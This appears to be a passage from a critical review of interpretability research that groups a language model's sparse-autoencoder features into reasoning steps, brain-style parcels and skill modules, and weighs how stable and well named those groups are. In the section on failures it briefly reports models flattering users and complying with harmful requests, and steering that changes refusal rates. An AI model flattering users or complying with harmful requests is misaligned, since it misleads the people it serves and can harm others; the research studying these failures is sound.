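To name the categories, they showed another language model examples from each one and asked for a title and a description. They scored each list on three measures, also with a language model:

1. *Consistency* is how accurately the scoring model can tell from the description which sentences belong to a category. The score is F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R.
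2. *Completeness* is how well the sentences fit the categories they ended up in, on a scale from 0 to 10. Sentences that suit no category lower the score.
3. *Independence* is the share of pairs of categories that the scoring model considers less than half similar. Ten categories make 45 pairs, so if nine pairs are too similar, the score is 36/45, or 0.80.

The overall score is the average of the three measures. Venhoff and colleagues computed it for six layers of each model and ten list sizes. Long lists often scored well, but gains levelled off between 10 and 20 categories, so they chose lists of about that length. Before comparing scores, they rescaled each measure so that a model's worst version got 0 and its best got 1. The rescaled scores help to choose between versions for one model, but they don't measure how good the best version is in absolute terms.

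The researchers also tried to measure independence by comparing the directions of the SAE's features. The similarities were consistently close to 1, so they didn't help in choosing a list, and the researchers used the scoring model's judgement of the descriptions instead. The independence score therefore depends on how different the descriptions sound. The directions were probably similar because averaged activations share a large common part, though the researchers don't test this.

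### What the lists contain

Every model has its own list of categories. The table groups the categories of three Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, by similarities in the categories' descriptions. Each of these models has ten categories.

| Kind of sentence | ORZ-0.5B | ORZ-1.5B | ORZ-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Algebraic Manipulation Steps; Arithmetic Computation; Symbolic Derivation | Substitution and Computation; Arithmetic Calculation Steps; Recording Mathematical Expressions | Performing Calculation Steps; Calculation Steps |
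| Formulas from memory | Stating Known Equations | Invoking Known Formulas and Laws; Retrieving Constants and Formulas | Recalling Standard Equations |
| Planning | Action Step Specification; Articulating Subtasks | Step-by-Step Planning; Subproblem Specification | Stepwise Analysis |
| Facts and definitions | Symbol and Term Definitions; Background Knowledge Statements | Asserting Propositions; Functional Explanation | Stating Background Knowledge; Conceptual Elaboration; Listing Given Data |
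| Stating the answer | Answer Declarations | Answer Declaration | Conclusion Statements |
| Legal reasoning | Legal Findings and Conclusions | none | Issue Spotting |
| Layout | none | none | Outline Headings |

Most of these categories are operations, and the three lists are broadly similar. Some categories also reflect subject or format. Two of the models have a category for law, but none has a comparable one for biology or economics. The many calculation categories probably result from the questions, since Venhoff and colleagues say their lists are biased towards mathematics.

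The two calculation categories of ORZ-7B seem to differ in format. The leading example of Performing Calculation Steps is a verbal introduction to a calculation, "Now, perform the multiplication:", while the leading example of the other category is a calculation written out in numbers. A psychologist would probably treat the introduction and the calculation as two parts of one step.

The names may also make the categories sound more like operations than they are. The naming model was instructed to identify "the precise cognitive function" of the sentences. To check the names for ORZ-7B, a person titled the categories in a 15-category version from the same kind of examples, without seeing the model's titles. The two sets of titles fully matched for eight categories. Where they differed, the person tended to name the subject, while the model named the operation. For instance, the person wrote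 "Calculate physical properties" where the model had written "Applying Known Formulas". Both titles may fit the examples equally well. Choosing between them would require checking whether the feature is also active when a model applies a known formula in another subject, such as accounting.

Venhoff and colleagues describe their method as free of assumptions about which steps should exist. This is true of the clustering, which used no labels, but less true of the cluster descriptions, because the naming instructions had an optional section with five example categories. Nearly every description in the three lists ends by excluding much the same things: planning, uncertainty, hypotheses, assumptions and definitions. These exclusions may well come from the examples.

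None of the 30 categories covers checking a result or backtracking (giving up on one approach and trying another). Both are among the four reasoning habits that Gandhi and colleagues listed by hand in 2025, along with setting subgoals and working backwards from the goal. The ORZ models may seldom do these things when answering MMLU-Pro questions, in which case the hand-made list doesn't suit them. Alternatively, the clustering may have missed a real operation because a sentence that checks a sum has almost the same average activation as one that does the sum. Some other models have categories that do seem to include checking, with names such as "Meta-Cognitive Check-ins".

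### Steering a model with the categories

A thinking model starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Venhoff and colleagues built their lists to test the idea that the base model can already carry out the individual steps and that further training mostly teaches it when to use them.

For each category, they trained a steering vector, a fixed direction that they add to the base model's activations to make it write the kind of sentence in that category. They then combined the two models. The base model writes the answer while the thinking model follows along. Where the two disagree about the next token, the SAE identifies which category the thinking model is in, and the researchers add that category's vector. A small extra network sets its strength. They measured success as the share of the gap recovered:

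(combined score − base score) / (thinking score − base score)

For example, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored 69.5%, the thinking model made from it scored 97.2%, and the combination scored 95.5%. The combination closed about 94% of the gap, with vectors added at only about 12% of tokens.

The results depended heavily on how the thinking model had been trained. Four models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, recovered about 76% of the gap on average across three sets of mathematics problems. Four models trained to imitate the output of a stronger model recovered only about 8%, and the two smallest lost accuracy on some of the tests. A ninth model, trained both ways, recovered about 20%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already has, while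 imitation also changes the steps themselves. They acknowledge that the figures might instead be low because they failed to find good vectors.

These figures come from a 2026 revision, which makes a narrower claim than the first version. The first version reported recovering up to 91% of the gap and based its conclusion mainly on imitation-trained models. But some of its gaps were tiny. On GSM8K, one model recovered 82% of a 2.2-point gap, a gain of 1.8 points.

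The larger gaps in the revision have a different problem. The same 32-billion-parameter base model scored 92.6% on GSM8K in the first version but about 69.5% in the second. In the revision, the researchers deliberately gave base models a bare prompt so that any reasoning would come from the steering. Other details may have changed too, but the base model could apparently already solve many of these problems when prompted differently. This fits the idea that base models can reason, but makes it less clear that the categories are needed to bring that reasoning out.

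In tests on two of the reinforcement-learning models, most of the gain from steering came from using the right category's vector at the right time. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for both models. Adding the vector of a randomly chosen category instead recovered only 20% to 28%. Replacing the vectors with random directions of the same length made the models perform worse than they did without steering.

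This is stronger evidence than a cluster of similar sentences, because it shows that the categories affect behaviour. That makes dividing reasoning into steps useful for steering, but the experiment doesn't show that this list is the best way to divide it. The researchers didn't train vectors on a hand-made list or on categories from another clustering method, and the first version says that either would probably work about as well. For some models, the steering also used only a few categories. For one with 14 billion parameters, Problem Restatement and Metacognitive Markers made up 99% of the steering on harder mathematics problems.

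### Parts of a model and human skills

Another way to look for operations is to start with psychologists' categories and check whether a model's parts fall into the same groups. Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) did this in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, using three models from the Llama 2 family with about seven billion parameters each. The parts they studied were modules, the large blocks of parameters that make up each layer.

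They used 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked ChatGPT which cognitive skills, such as working memory or planning, each question requires. To link the question sets to modules, they pruned the model for each set, which means removing the parameters that matter least for those questions. A module that kept most of its parameters was important for that set. Finally, they combined the two kinds of link:

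link(skill, module) = Σ over question sets of (number of questions that need the skill) × (importance of the module)

Two skills are related if they link strongly to the same modules, and two modules are related if they link strongly to the same skills. The researchers divided both networks into communities, which are groups with more internal links than expected by chance.

The communities of skills didn't match the categories from cognitive science, which include memory, executive function, language and social cognition. But the communities of modules did have different mixtures of skills. Bhandari and colleagues contrast this with the human brain, where they say each type of skill tends to have its own region. However, brain regions such as the insula are active during many kinds of task, so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

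A more serious problem is that the links between skills and modules depend on ChatGPT's labels. If ChatGPT gave the labels "reasoning" and "working memory" to exactly the same questions, the two skills would have identical counts for every question set, so the formula would give them identical links to every module, however the model answered the questions. The communities of skills may therefore largely reflect which skills ChatGPT tends to list together. The question sets also differ in subject, and many come from exams in a single field. A community of modules that seems linked to planning might instead be linked to the subjects whose questions ChatGPT tends to label as needing planning.

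The researchers tested the communities by further training the models on questions that matched a community's skills. In one condition they changed only the modules in that community, and in another the same number of modules chosen at random. Training the matching community changed its parameters the most, but didn't clearly improve accuracy more than training random modules. Training all the modules worked best. If a community carried out the skills linked to it, training it should have helped more than training random modules. Either these models spread their skills too widely for modules to separate them, or the labels didn't identify the skills the models use.

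## What does a brain-style atlas of a language model show?

Bhandari and colleagues' groups of modules depended on ChatGPT's judgement of which skills each question needs. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, a preprint from July 2026, Sun, Lu and colleagues grouped a model's SAE features by their activity, much as neuroscientists divide the cortex into regions, and only then had a language model name the groups. They then linked the groups to capabilities, to failures such as hallucination (stating something false as fact) and to human brain scans. Their study is probably the closest anyone has come to applying the methods of cognitive brain mapping to a language model.

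The groups respond to recognisable kinds of text, and changing their activity affects what the models write. It is less clear that the groups correspond to cognitive functions, partly because the researchers often used the groups' written descriptions both to build and to test the atlas.

### From 5,683 papers to 270 parcels

Sun and colleagues drew their list of capabilities from 5,683 papers on language models, published at major AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. They extracted the terms researchers use for what models can do and merged overlapping ones, which left 45 capabilities, including logical reasoning, attention, verification and fairness. They built the atlas from 49 datasets that researchers use to measure these capabilities.

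They ran questions and answers from these datasets through three models: Gemma2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma2-9B-IT, which Google trained further to follow instructions. For each sentence of an answer, they averaged the activation of every SAE feature. Because the answers came from the datasets, the atlas describes a model's activity while it reads reference answers, including some it could not have produced itself.

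For Gemma2-2B, which has 26 layers and 16,384 features per layer, this gives a table with about 426,000 columns. The researchers removed features that were active on less than 3% of sentences (1% for Llama). They then scored the selectivity of each remaining feature from its activations *x*:

G(x) = 1 − mean(|x|)² / mean(x²)

A feature that is equally active on every sentence scores 0. One that is equally active on a tenth of the sentences and inactive on the rest scores 1 − 0.1²/0.1, or 0.9. The atlas of Gemma2-2B uses only the more selective half of the features. This excludes features that respond to almost everything, while the earlier step removes features for anything rare in the datasets. If language models have the long tail of rare skills that Michaud and colleagues propose, most of it is probably missing from the atlas.

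The researchers compressed each feature's activations into a shorter profile and assigned the feature to the parcel with the lowest cost:

J(j, p) = 1 − cos(zⱼ, μₚ) + 0.01 × Σₗ r(p, l) × |l − lⱼ|

Here zⱼ is the profile of feature *j*, μₚ is the average profile of parcel *p*, lⱼ is the feature's layer, and r(p, l) is the share of the parcel's features in layer *l*. The first part of the cost is low if the feature responds like the rest of the parcel, and the second is low if the parcel's features come from nearby layers. Suppose a feature has a similarity of 0.70 to a parcel in its own layer and 0.75 to a parcel ten layers away. The cost is 0.30 for the nearer parcel and 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.35 for the other, so the feature joins the nearer one even though it responds slightly more like the other. Parcels can still span several layers, and each feature belongs to only one parcel.

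To choose the number of parcels, Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and scored each version:

C(k) = 0.4 × clustering quality + 0.3 × description quality + 0.3 × (1 − redundancy)

The researchers rescaled each measure so that the worst version got 0 and the best got 1. One measure is a standard statistic for clustering quality. The other two, which make up 60% of the score, rely on a language model's ratings of how specific, faithful and distinct the parcels' written descriptions are. The researchers say they used these ratings only to choose a level of detail, not as evidence for the atlas. The score was highest at 270 parcels for both Gemma models and 240 for Llama. Since 270 is close to the largest number they tried, a wider search might have found a higher score with more parcels.

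### Naming the parcels and linking them to capabilities

GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, wrote a name for each parcel, a description of 100 to 200 words and a short account of the parcel's role. Its prompt contained up to 50 of the examples that most activated the parcel, along with keywords and a summary of which datasets such examples came from. The researchers call the resulting descriptions a "cognitive atlas", the same name as Poldrack's project, although a language model wrote these entries.

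Many of the parcels' names sound like operations even when their descriptions are about subject matter. Examples are "Exit Action Module", which responds to phrases such as "got out of the truck", "Playground Scene Encoding" and "Bedtime Narrative Processor". All three probably reflect TinyStories, one of the 49 datasets, which consists of stories written in words a small child would understand. Despite the penalty for redundancy, three parcels are called "Basic Arithmetic Reasoning" and two are called "Country Identification".

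The researchers linked parcels to capabilities using three kinds of evidence:

1. *Activation* is how active the parcel is on the datasets for that capability.
2. *Intervention* is how much the probability of the correct answer changes when they add the parcel's feature directions to the model's activations or subtract them.
3. *Text similarity* is how alike the written descriptions of the parcel and the capability are, according to a separate model that converts text into vectors.

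They averaged the first two for each dataset, then combined the datasets for a capability into a single score R. With Q for text similarity, the link between capability *c* and parcel *p* is

M(c, p) = 0.5 × z(R) + 0.5 × z(Q)

where z puts the two scores on the same scale. Text similarity therefore gets half the weight, and activation and intervention get about a quarter each.

This matters because several capabilities share the same data. MMLU, a large set of exam questions, is the only dataset listed for five of them: few-shot learning, zero-shot learning, prompt learning, contextual learning and knowledge learning. These five must have the same value of R in any given parcel, so any difference between their links comes only from the wording of their descriptions. The atlas therefore provides no evidence from the model's activity that they are five capabilities and not one. Code generation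 and programming also share a single dataset.

Sun and colleagues also sorted the capabilities into four levels (perception, representation, abstraction and application), based partly on Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals. The descriptions of parcels linked to a level are generally closer to that level's description than to those of the other levels. This only weakly supports the levels, because text similarity helped to create the links. In another experiment, small models were trained from scratch to answer questions that combine two facts, such as who shares a birthday with a given person. They learned to answer more accurately if they also practised finding or recalling single facts. This is good evidence that one skill supports another in training, but the experiment didn't involve the parcels.

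### Testing the parcels

The table gives the main results for the three models. For Gemma2-2B, some appear only in charts.

| Measure | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parcels | 270 | 270 | 240 |
| Similarity of top texts within a parcel | 0.638 | 0.551 | 0.628 |
| Similarity of top texts between parcels | 0.433 | 0.421 | 0.434 |
| Correlation of predicted and actual activation | chart only | 0.210 | 0.270 |
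| Same correlation for the best baseline | chart only | 0.150 | 0.170 |
| Change in log probability, top linked parcel suppressed | chart only | −0.110 | −1.082 |
| Change in log probability, unlinked parcel suppressed | chart only | −0.034 | −0.172 |

The first test compared the ten texts that activated each parcel most. In Gemma2-2B, texts within a parcel had an average similarity of 0.638, against 0.433 for texts from different parcels. The test statistic is the highest possible for 270 parcels, so similarity must have been higher within the parcel for every one of them. This shows that the parcels are not random collections of features. But features active on the same sentences usually have similar top texts, so a parcel that responds to playground stories would pass this test as easily as one that performs deduction.

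The second test is more demanding because a plausible description can fail it. The researchers took up to 500 examples from each of 40 held-out datasets. For each example, they used text similarity to pick ten likely parcels, then had GPT-OSS-20B estimate from the descriptions how likely each parcel was to be active. In Gemma2-2B, these predictions matched the real activations better than predictions based on random clusters, individual neurons or keywords alone. The correlations for the two larger models were also better than the baselines, but at 0.210 and 0.270 they were low, so the descriptions account for only about 4% and 7% of the variation in activity.

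The third test showed that suppressing a parcel affects a model's answers. In Llama, suppressing the parcel most strongly linked to a capability lowered the average log probability of the correct answer's tokens by 1.082, which cut the probability of a typical token by about 66%. Suppressing an unlinked parcel cut it by about 16%. In Gemma2-9B-IT, the corresponding cuts were only 10% and 3%.

It is less clear that this confirms the links, because the researchers had already chosen them partly by suppressing parcels at the same strength and measuring the same change in probability. They report using held-out examples, where available, to test activation, but don't say whether they did so for suppression. They also ran the comparison in reverse, between linked and unlinked capabilities. In the two larger models, three of the six reverse comparisons were not statistically significant, so the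 evidence that a parcel matters specifically to its linked capabilities is mixed.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether strengthening a parcel makes the model's output more like the parcel's description. For each example, they tried several strengths and kept the highest similarity score, which favours a positive result. If a change were equally likely to raise or lower the score, the best of four independent attempts would still raise it 94% of the time. They also left out examples where the text did not change. A fairer test would fix the strength in advance and compare the result with that of strengthening a randomly chosen parcel.

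### Stability and human checks

The researchers repeated the clustering of Gemma2-2B with 16 combinations of settings, changing the number of iterations and how much variation in the features' activity they kept when compressing the profiles. To compare two versions, they matched each parcel to the most similar one in the other version and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two parcels combined. This overlap averaged 0.786 across all pairs of versions, far above chance.

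The number of iterations made almost no difference, but the amount of compression did. Versions that kept 85% and 90% of the variation were practically identical, while the version that kept 80%, the threshold used for the published atlas, matched them with a score of only 0.725. Two parcels of 100 features with that score would share about 84, so the published parcels are recognisable in the other versions, but roughly one feature in six changes parcel. The analysis did not vary the datasets, which probably matter more. For instance, removing the children's stories might eliminate some parcels.

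Three people with undergraduate training in computer science reviewed the descriptions of 60 parcels. By majority vote, 52 passed, 4 partly passed and 2 failed, and there was no majority on the other 2. Unlike the person in Venhoff and colleagues' check, the reviewers saw the language model's description next to the examples it had used, so they judged whether the description was plausible, not whether they would have written it. Including some descriptions that belonged to other parcels would have helped show how often reviewers accept a wrong one.

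### Matching parcels across models

Sun and colleagues report that the three models are organised in partly the same way. To match a parcel in one model with a parcel in another, they found the five most similar descriptions and had GPT-OSS-20B rate how similar the functions were. The final score weighted text similarity at 0.4 and the rating at 0.6. When the models processed the same sentences, activity was more strongly correlated between matched parcels than between random pairs.

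The correlated activity is evidence for the matches, because the matching didn't use it directly. But the descriptions summarise the text that activates each parcel, so two parcels described as handling arithmetic should both be active on arithmetic problems. They would both be active even if one model calculated the answer and the other only recognised that the text contained numbers. The same would be true if most parcels in the two models had no counterpart, because the method selects the best available match.

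Human reviewers compared 100 matched pairs from the two Gemma models. They judged 53 to be identical in function, 24 partly similar and 21 different, with no majority on 2. The 21 judged different are notable because the researchers had selected the pairs for having similar descriptions. A stronger test would pair parcels by their activity on some datasets, check the pairs on other datasets, and only then compare the descriptions. Agreement between the descriptions would then be much better evidence of a shared set of functions.

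### Explaining and correcting failures

Neuroscientists have learned much about brain functions from the abilities patients lose after an injury. Sun and colleagues similarly compare parcel activity when a model behaves well with activity when it hallucinates, gives a biased answer, complies with a harmful request or flatters the user.

The researchers conclude that hallucination has at least two mechanisms. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, parcels for checking facts were more active in true answers, while parcels for looking up facts were more active in false ones. On NQ-Open, which asks direct factual questions, several lookup parcels were more active in true answers. The researchers interpret the TruthfulQA pattern as a failure to evaluate what the model retrieves, and the NQ-Open pattern as a failure to coordinate retrieval.

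There is a simpler explanation for some of this. "Country Identification" was more active in false answers on TruthfulQA and in true answers on NQ-Open, by almost the same amount. The parcel may be active whenever a question is about countries, and such questions could be tricky in TruthfulQA and easy in NQ-Open. Comparing true and false answers to the same question would help rule this out. The "verification" capability has another problem. TruthfulQA is the only dataset the researchers list for it, and they linked it to parcels partly because those parcels affected the probability of correct answers on TruthfulQA. It isn't surprising, then, that it was more active in true answers there.

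The researchers also used the parcels to detect failures in finished responses. For hallucination, the average AUC was 0.681 in Gemma2-2B and 0.840 in Gemma2-9B-IT, better than the other methods they tried. For bias in Gemma2-2B, it was 1.000, but an ordinary classifier trained on the model's activations reached 0.999, so the parcels added almost nothing. For harmful requests, the AUC was about 0.99 in both models, but they did not compare this with a classifier trained on activations, and a finished refusal is usually easy to tell from a finished answer.

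Steering had its largest effect on refusals. Strengthening and suppressing a few parcels raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, from 38.3% to 98.6%. In Llama, the rate rose only from 72.4% to 79.8%. Flattery of users fell by only a few percentage points in every model. The Gemma2-2B result shows that these parcels can control refusal in that model. But a model that refused everything would score 100% on AdvBench, and the researchers don't report how steering affected responses to harmless requests or what happened when they steered the same number of random parcels.

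### Predicting human brain activity

Sun and colleagues next checked whether the parcels of Gemma2-2B could predict brain activity in people listening to stories. They gave the model the same stories, fitted a regression from its 270 parcels to the fMRI signal, and tested the predictions on a held-out story. Across ten language-related regions, the average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.407. The best baseline, which used the model's ordinary activations, reached 0.367.

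This is a clear improvement, but the grouping into parcels may not be the reason. The baseline had 2,304 predictors, about the number of dimensions in one layer, while the parcels gave 270 predictors that combine information from all 26 layers. Regressions with fewer predictors are easier to fit to limited brain data. Better comparisons would have been random groups of SAE features or the individual features, which *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) relates to brain responses.

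The advantage was smaller in the two-step task, a test of how people make decisions. Participants make a first choice that usually, but not always, leads to a particular second choice, which may earn a reward. The task is designed to distinguish planning ahead, which takes into account where each first choice is likely to lead, from habit, which tends to repeat whatever was last rewarded. The parcels predicted brain activity with an average correlation of 0.355, against 0.344 for the best baseline and 0.339 for BERT, a much older language model. The researchers used only 10 of the 94 available participants, to save computing time. A gap of 0.011 in ten people is little reason to prefer the parcels, but it would be easy to check the result in the other 84, whose data already exist.

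They then used the parcels to improve a psychological model of the task. A standard model mixes planning and habit in fixed proportions. An AI agent received people's choices and a summary of which parcels were active when the language model predicted those choices well. It proposed additions such as fatigue and a balance between planning and habit that shifts with uncertainty. A second agent received only the choices. Both new models fitted held-out participants better than the standard one on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower score is better, and the one based on parcels did best:

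| Model | Parameters | AIC, first dataset | AIC, second dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 5 | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Guided by choices alone | 18 | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Guided by choices and parcels | 24 | 262.45 | 465.95 |

This is the part of the project closest to Poldrack and Yarkoni's aim of revising psychological theories, but the result depends on the penalty for complexity. The AIC adds 2 points per parameter, while the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) would add about 5.5 for the 250 trials that participants in the first dataset completed on average. Under the BIC, the parcel-guided model would come last in both datasets, about 60 points behind the standard model. The researchers also refitted every model to each held-out person's choices before scoring it, so they did not test whether the new mechanisms predict choices the model was not fitted to. The agents' proposals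 also involve some randomness, so it would take several runs to show that the parcels made the difference.

### Other maps of language models

No independent group appears to have replicated NeuroCogMap yet, but researchers have tried other ways of mapping language models with methods from neuroscience. An earlier study, *Brain-like Functional Organization within Large Language Models* (2024), starts from functional brain networks and pairs them directly with groups of artificial neurons. This makes models easier to compare with brains, but processing that only language models do would be hard to find this way.

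In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin instead look at how features are connected. They recorded which features were active together in two small Gemma 3 models as the models processed a million tokens of educational web text. They then checked the resulting networks for properties such as distinct communities and highly connected hubs, with tools that neuroscientists use on the cortex. The text was not chosen to represent a list of capabilities, so groups found this way would depend less on researchers' choice of benchmarks. However, a model could have the same overall pattern of connections as a brain without dividing its work into the same functions.

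*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Hu and colleagues, covers a much smaller scale but tests its groups more strictly. The researchers used a handful of prompts to find groups of SAE features for particular concepts, such as a country, and for relations, such as "capital city of". Removing a group changed the model's answers predictably, and strengthening one made the model answer as if asked about something else. Strengthening a concept and a relation together produced answers that reflected both changes, so a question about the capital of one country could in principle become a question about the language of another.

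Predicting the specific wrong answer a model will give is a more informative test than measuring a fall in the probability of the correct answer, because many kinds of damage can make a model wrong, but few would produce the predicted error. Researchers could apply this test to some of NeuroCogMap's parcels. For example, if the "Contradiction Detection" parcel does what its name suggests, strengthening it should make a model judge two compatible sentences contradictory without affecting its arithmetic.

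## Are the groups found in language models stable and correctly named?

Most attempts to group the internal activity of language models, including NeuroCogMap, start from SAE features. Researchers usually take one SAE per layer and treat its features as fixed. But if a second SAE for the same layer learned different features, the groups could change too. Even a stable group could have the wrong name, since the name usually comes from the text on which its features are most active.

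### Training the same SAE twice

An SAE starts training with random weights generated from a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seeds. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in another, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity to its partner was at least 0.7, both in the weights that detect the feature and in the direction it contributes to the activation.

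In Pythia 160M, a small model, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each shared only 42% of them. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features still had accurate descriptions. One marked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. An accurate description therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would produce the same feature.

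Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature recurred. On average, a feature recurred in about 75% of the other runs, but about 52% of features recurred in nearly every run and about 10% in almost none. The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing a set of them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. So the instability is less of a problem for a grouping that weights features by their effect on the model than for one that weights them all equally.

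These percentages also depend on how the SAE is set up. In a common design called TopK, the SAE keeps only the *k* most active features for each token. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable with *k* at 64, about 56% at 128 and almost none at 256. It also reports that statistics from a single run predict fairly well which features are stable, with an AUC of 0.869. A researcher could therefore leave out the features least likely to be stable before clustering, without training dozens of SAEs.

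Paulo and Belrose learned from the team at Google DeepMind that all the SAEs in Google's public collection for its Gemma 2 models started from the same seed. That collection alone therefore can't be used to measure how much a grouping depends on the seed. The shared seed may also make features in different layers look more alike than they otherwise would.

### Larger SAEs and split features

An SAE's size also affects which features it finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough SAE would find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be divided further. They compared eight SAEs for GPT-2, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checking whether the smaller one then reproduced the model's activations more accurately.

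Some of the larger SAE's features improved the result, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the SAE with 768 had nothing like it. Of the 1,536 features, 657 (43%) had no close match in the smaller SAE. Other features made the result worse because the smaller SAE already contained the same information, which was then counted twice.

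Many of the overlapping features come from splitting, in which one feature in a small SAE becomes several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. A clustering method that counts all features equally would then give base64 three times as much weight. If the number of groups is fixed, base64 is more likely to get its own group, at the expense of subjects whose features did not split.

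Larger SAEs also combine features, so splitting does more than add finer entries under the old ones, which would be fairly harmless. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and needs two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine features, one for each combination, and needs only one at a time. Training favours the nine features because it rewards an SAE for using few at once.

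A researcher could recover two groups, colour and shape, from the six features, because an object has only one colour and one shape. That division is much harder to recover from the nine features. "Blue square" belongs with "blue circle" by colour and with "red square" by shape, but a method that assigns each feature to only one group can group it by only one of these.

Real features also seem to be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the first SAE's feature directions to see whether they could be rebuilt from simpler parts. The direction for Albert Einstein split into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only about 55%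 of the variation in the directions.

### Absorption

Splitting leaves related features that a researcher can recognise. Absorption is harder to notice, because a general feature does not activate in cases it should cover. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead and also carried the information about the first letter. Removing that feature made the model much worse at naming the letter. Removing everything in the feature's direction except the "starts with S" part had no significant effect.

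The cause is again that training rewards the SAE for using few features. Whenever "short" appears, "starts with S" is also true, so the SAE can use one fewer feature by building "starts with S" into the feature for "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with a general feature active on 25% of inputs and a specific one active on 5%, always together with the general one. They also found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones.

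Absorption can change how features are clustered. In the simulation, out of 1,000 tokens, the general feature should be active on 250 and the specific one on 50 of those. Their phi coefficient, the measure of association Li and colleagues used to group features, would be 0.40. After absorption, the general feature is active only on the other 200 tokens, so the two are never active together and the coefficient drops to −0.11. A method that groups features that are active together would then separate a category from one of its members.

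Some methods are less vulnerable to absorption. Li and colleagues counted features over blocks of 256 tokens. A block containing "short" probably contains other words beginning with S, so the feature for "short" and the feature for words beginning with S would both still be active. In the Ising model that Bhalla and colleagues used, strong negative links also count as a reason to group features. However, neither method was designed to deal with absorption.

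### Do "reasoning features" respond to reasoning?

Several research groups have looked for reasoning in language models by finding features that are more active on worked solutions than on other text. This method is a contrast, as in brain imaging, and it can likewise pick up differences other than the intended one. Worked solutions also contain more phrases such as "wait" and "let's break this down". In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features respond to reasoning or to such phrases.

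One study examined 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, the researchers chose the 100 features whose activity differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then took web text that involved no reasoning and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each feature. If a feature responded to reasoning itself, this should have had little effect. But the insertions made between 45% and 90% of the features significantly more active.

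That range includes features with only a small response. In the 14 combinations for the three main models, between 23% and 66% of features had a large response (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations). Ma and colleagues also tried several kinds of insertion and classified each feature by the kind that worked best, which makes it easier for a feature to fail. But they got similar results with two other ways of choosing the candidates.

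In a harder test of the features that passed, the language model Gemini 3 Pro proposed what pattern each feature detected and tried to write two kinds of counterexample, in up to ten attempts. One kind was text without reasoning that still activated the feature at more than half its highest level on real reasoning. The other was a paraphrase of a passage that had strongly activated the feature, with the reasoning unchanged, on which activation fell below 5% of that highest level. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to planning phrases or to formal openings such as "We are given".

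This is strong evidence against labelling a feature "reasoning" just because it passes a contrast, but weaker evidence that no reasoning feature exists. The same language model wrote the counterexamples and gave the final verdict, and a determined search might find exceptions to almost any label. It would help to know how often this method rejects an undisputed label, such as "French text".

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might favour the phrases. Suppose that reasoning text adds one unit of activity along the direction for "wait", and another unit spread evenly over 100 directions because people can express the same reasoning in many ways. Each of those 100 directions gets only 0.1, because the squares must add up to 1 (100 × 0.1² = 1). A standard penalty on activity shrinks every value by a fixed amount and sets values smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, an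 idealised SAE keeps 0.8 of the signal for "wait" and none of the signal for the reasoning.

Reasoning could still be spread over many features, as they acknowledge, so a group might capture it even if no single feature does. But if each feature in a group responds to a stock phrase, the group may be just a collection of phrases. The insertion test would work well for Venhoff and colleagues' categories. For example, a researcher could add "Now, perform the multiplication:" to a paragraph that contains no multiplication and check whether a calculation category becomes active.

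Ma and colleagues report that strengthening three of the features had little effect on performance, but in their own results, accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature and to 20.2% with another. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the model had probably stopped answering properly. The drops are therefore little evidence of whether the features had anything to do with reasoning.

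### Labels and the effects of steering

Researchers often check a feature's label by strengthening or suppressing the feature and seeing whether the output changes as expected. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that a single test at one strength is not enough. They tested features at several strengths, alone and in combination, and compared the results with those of random directions.

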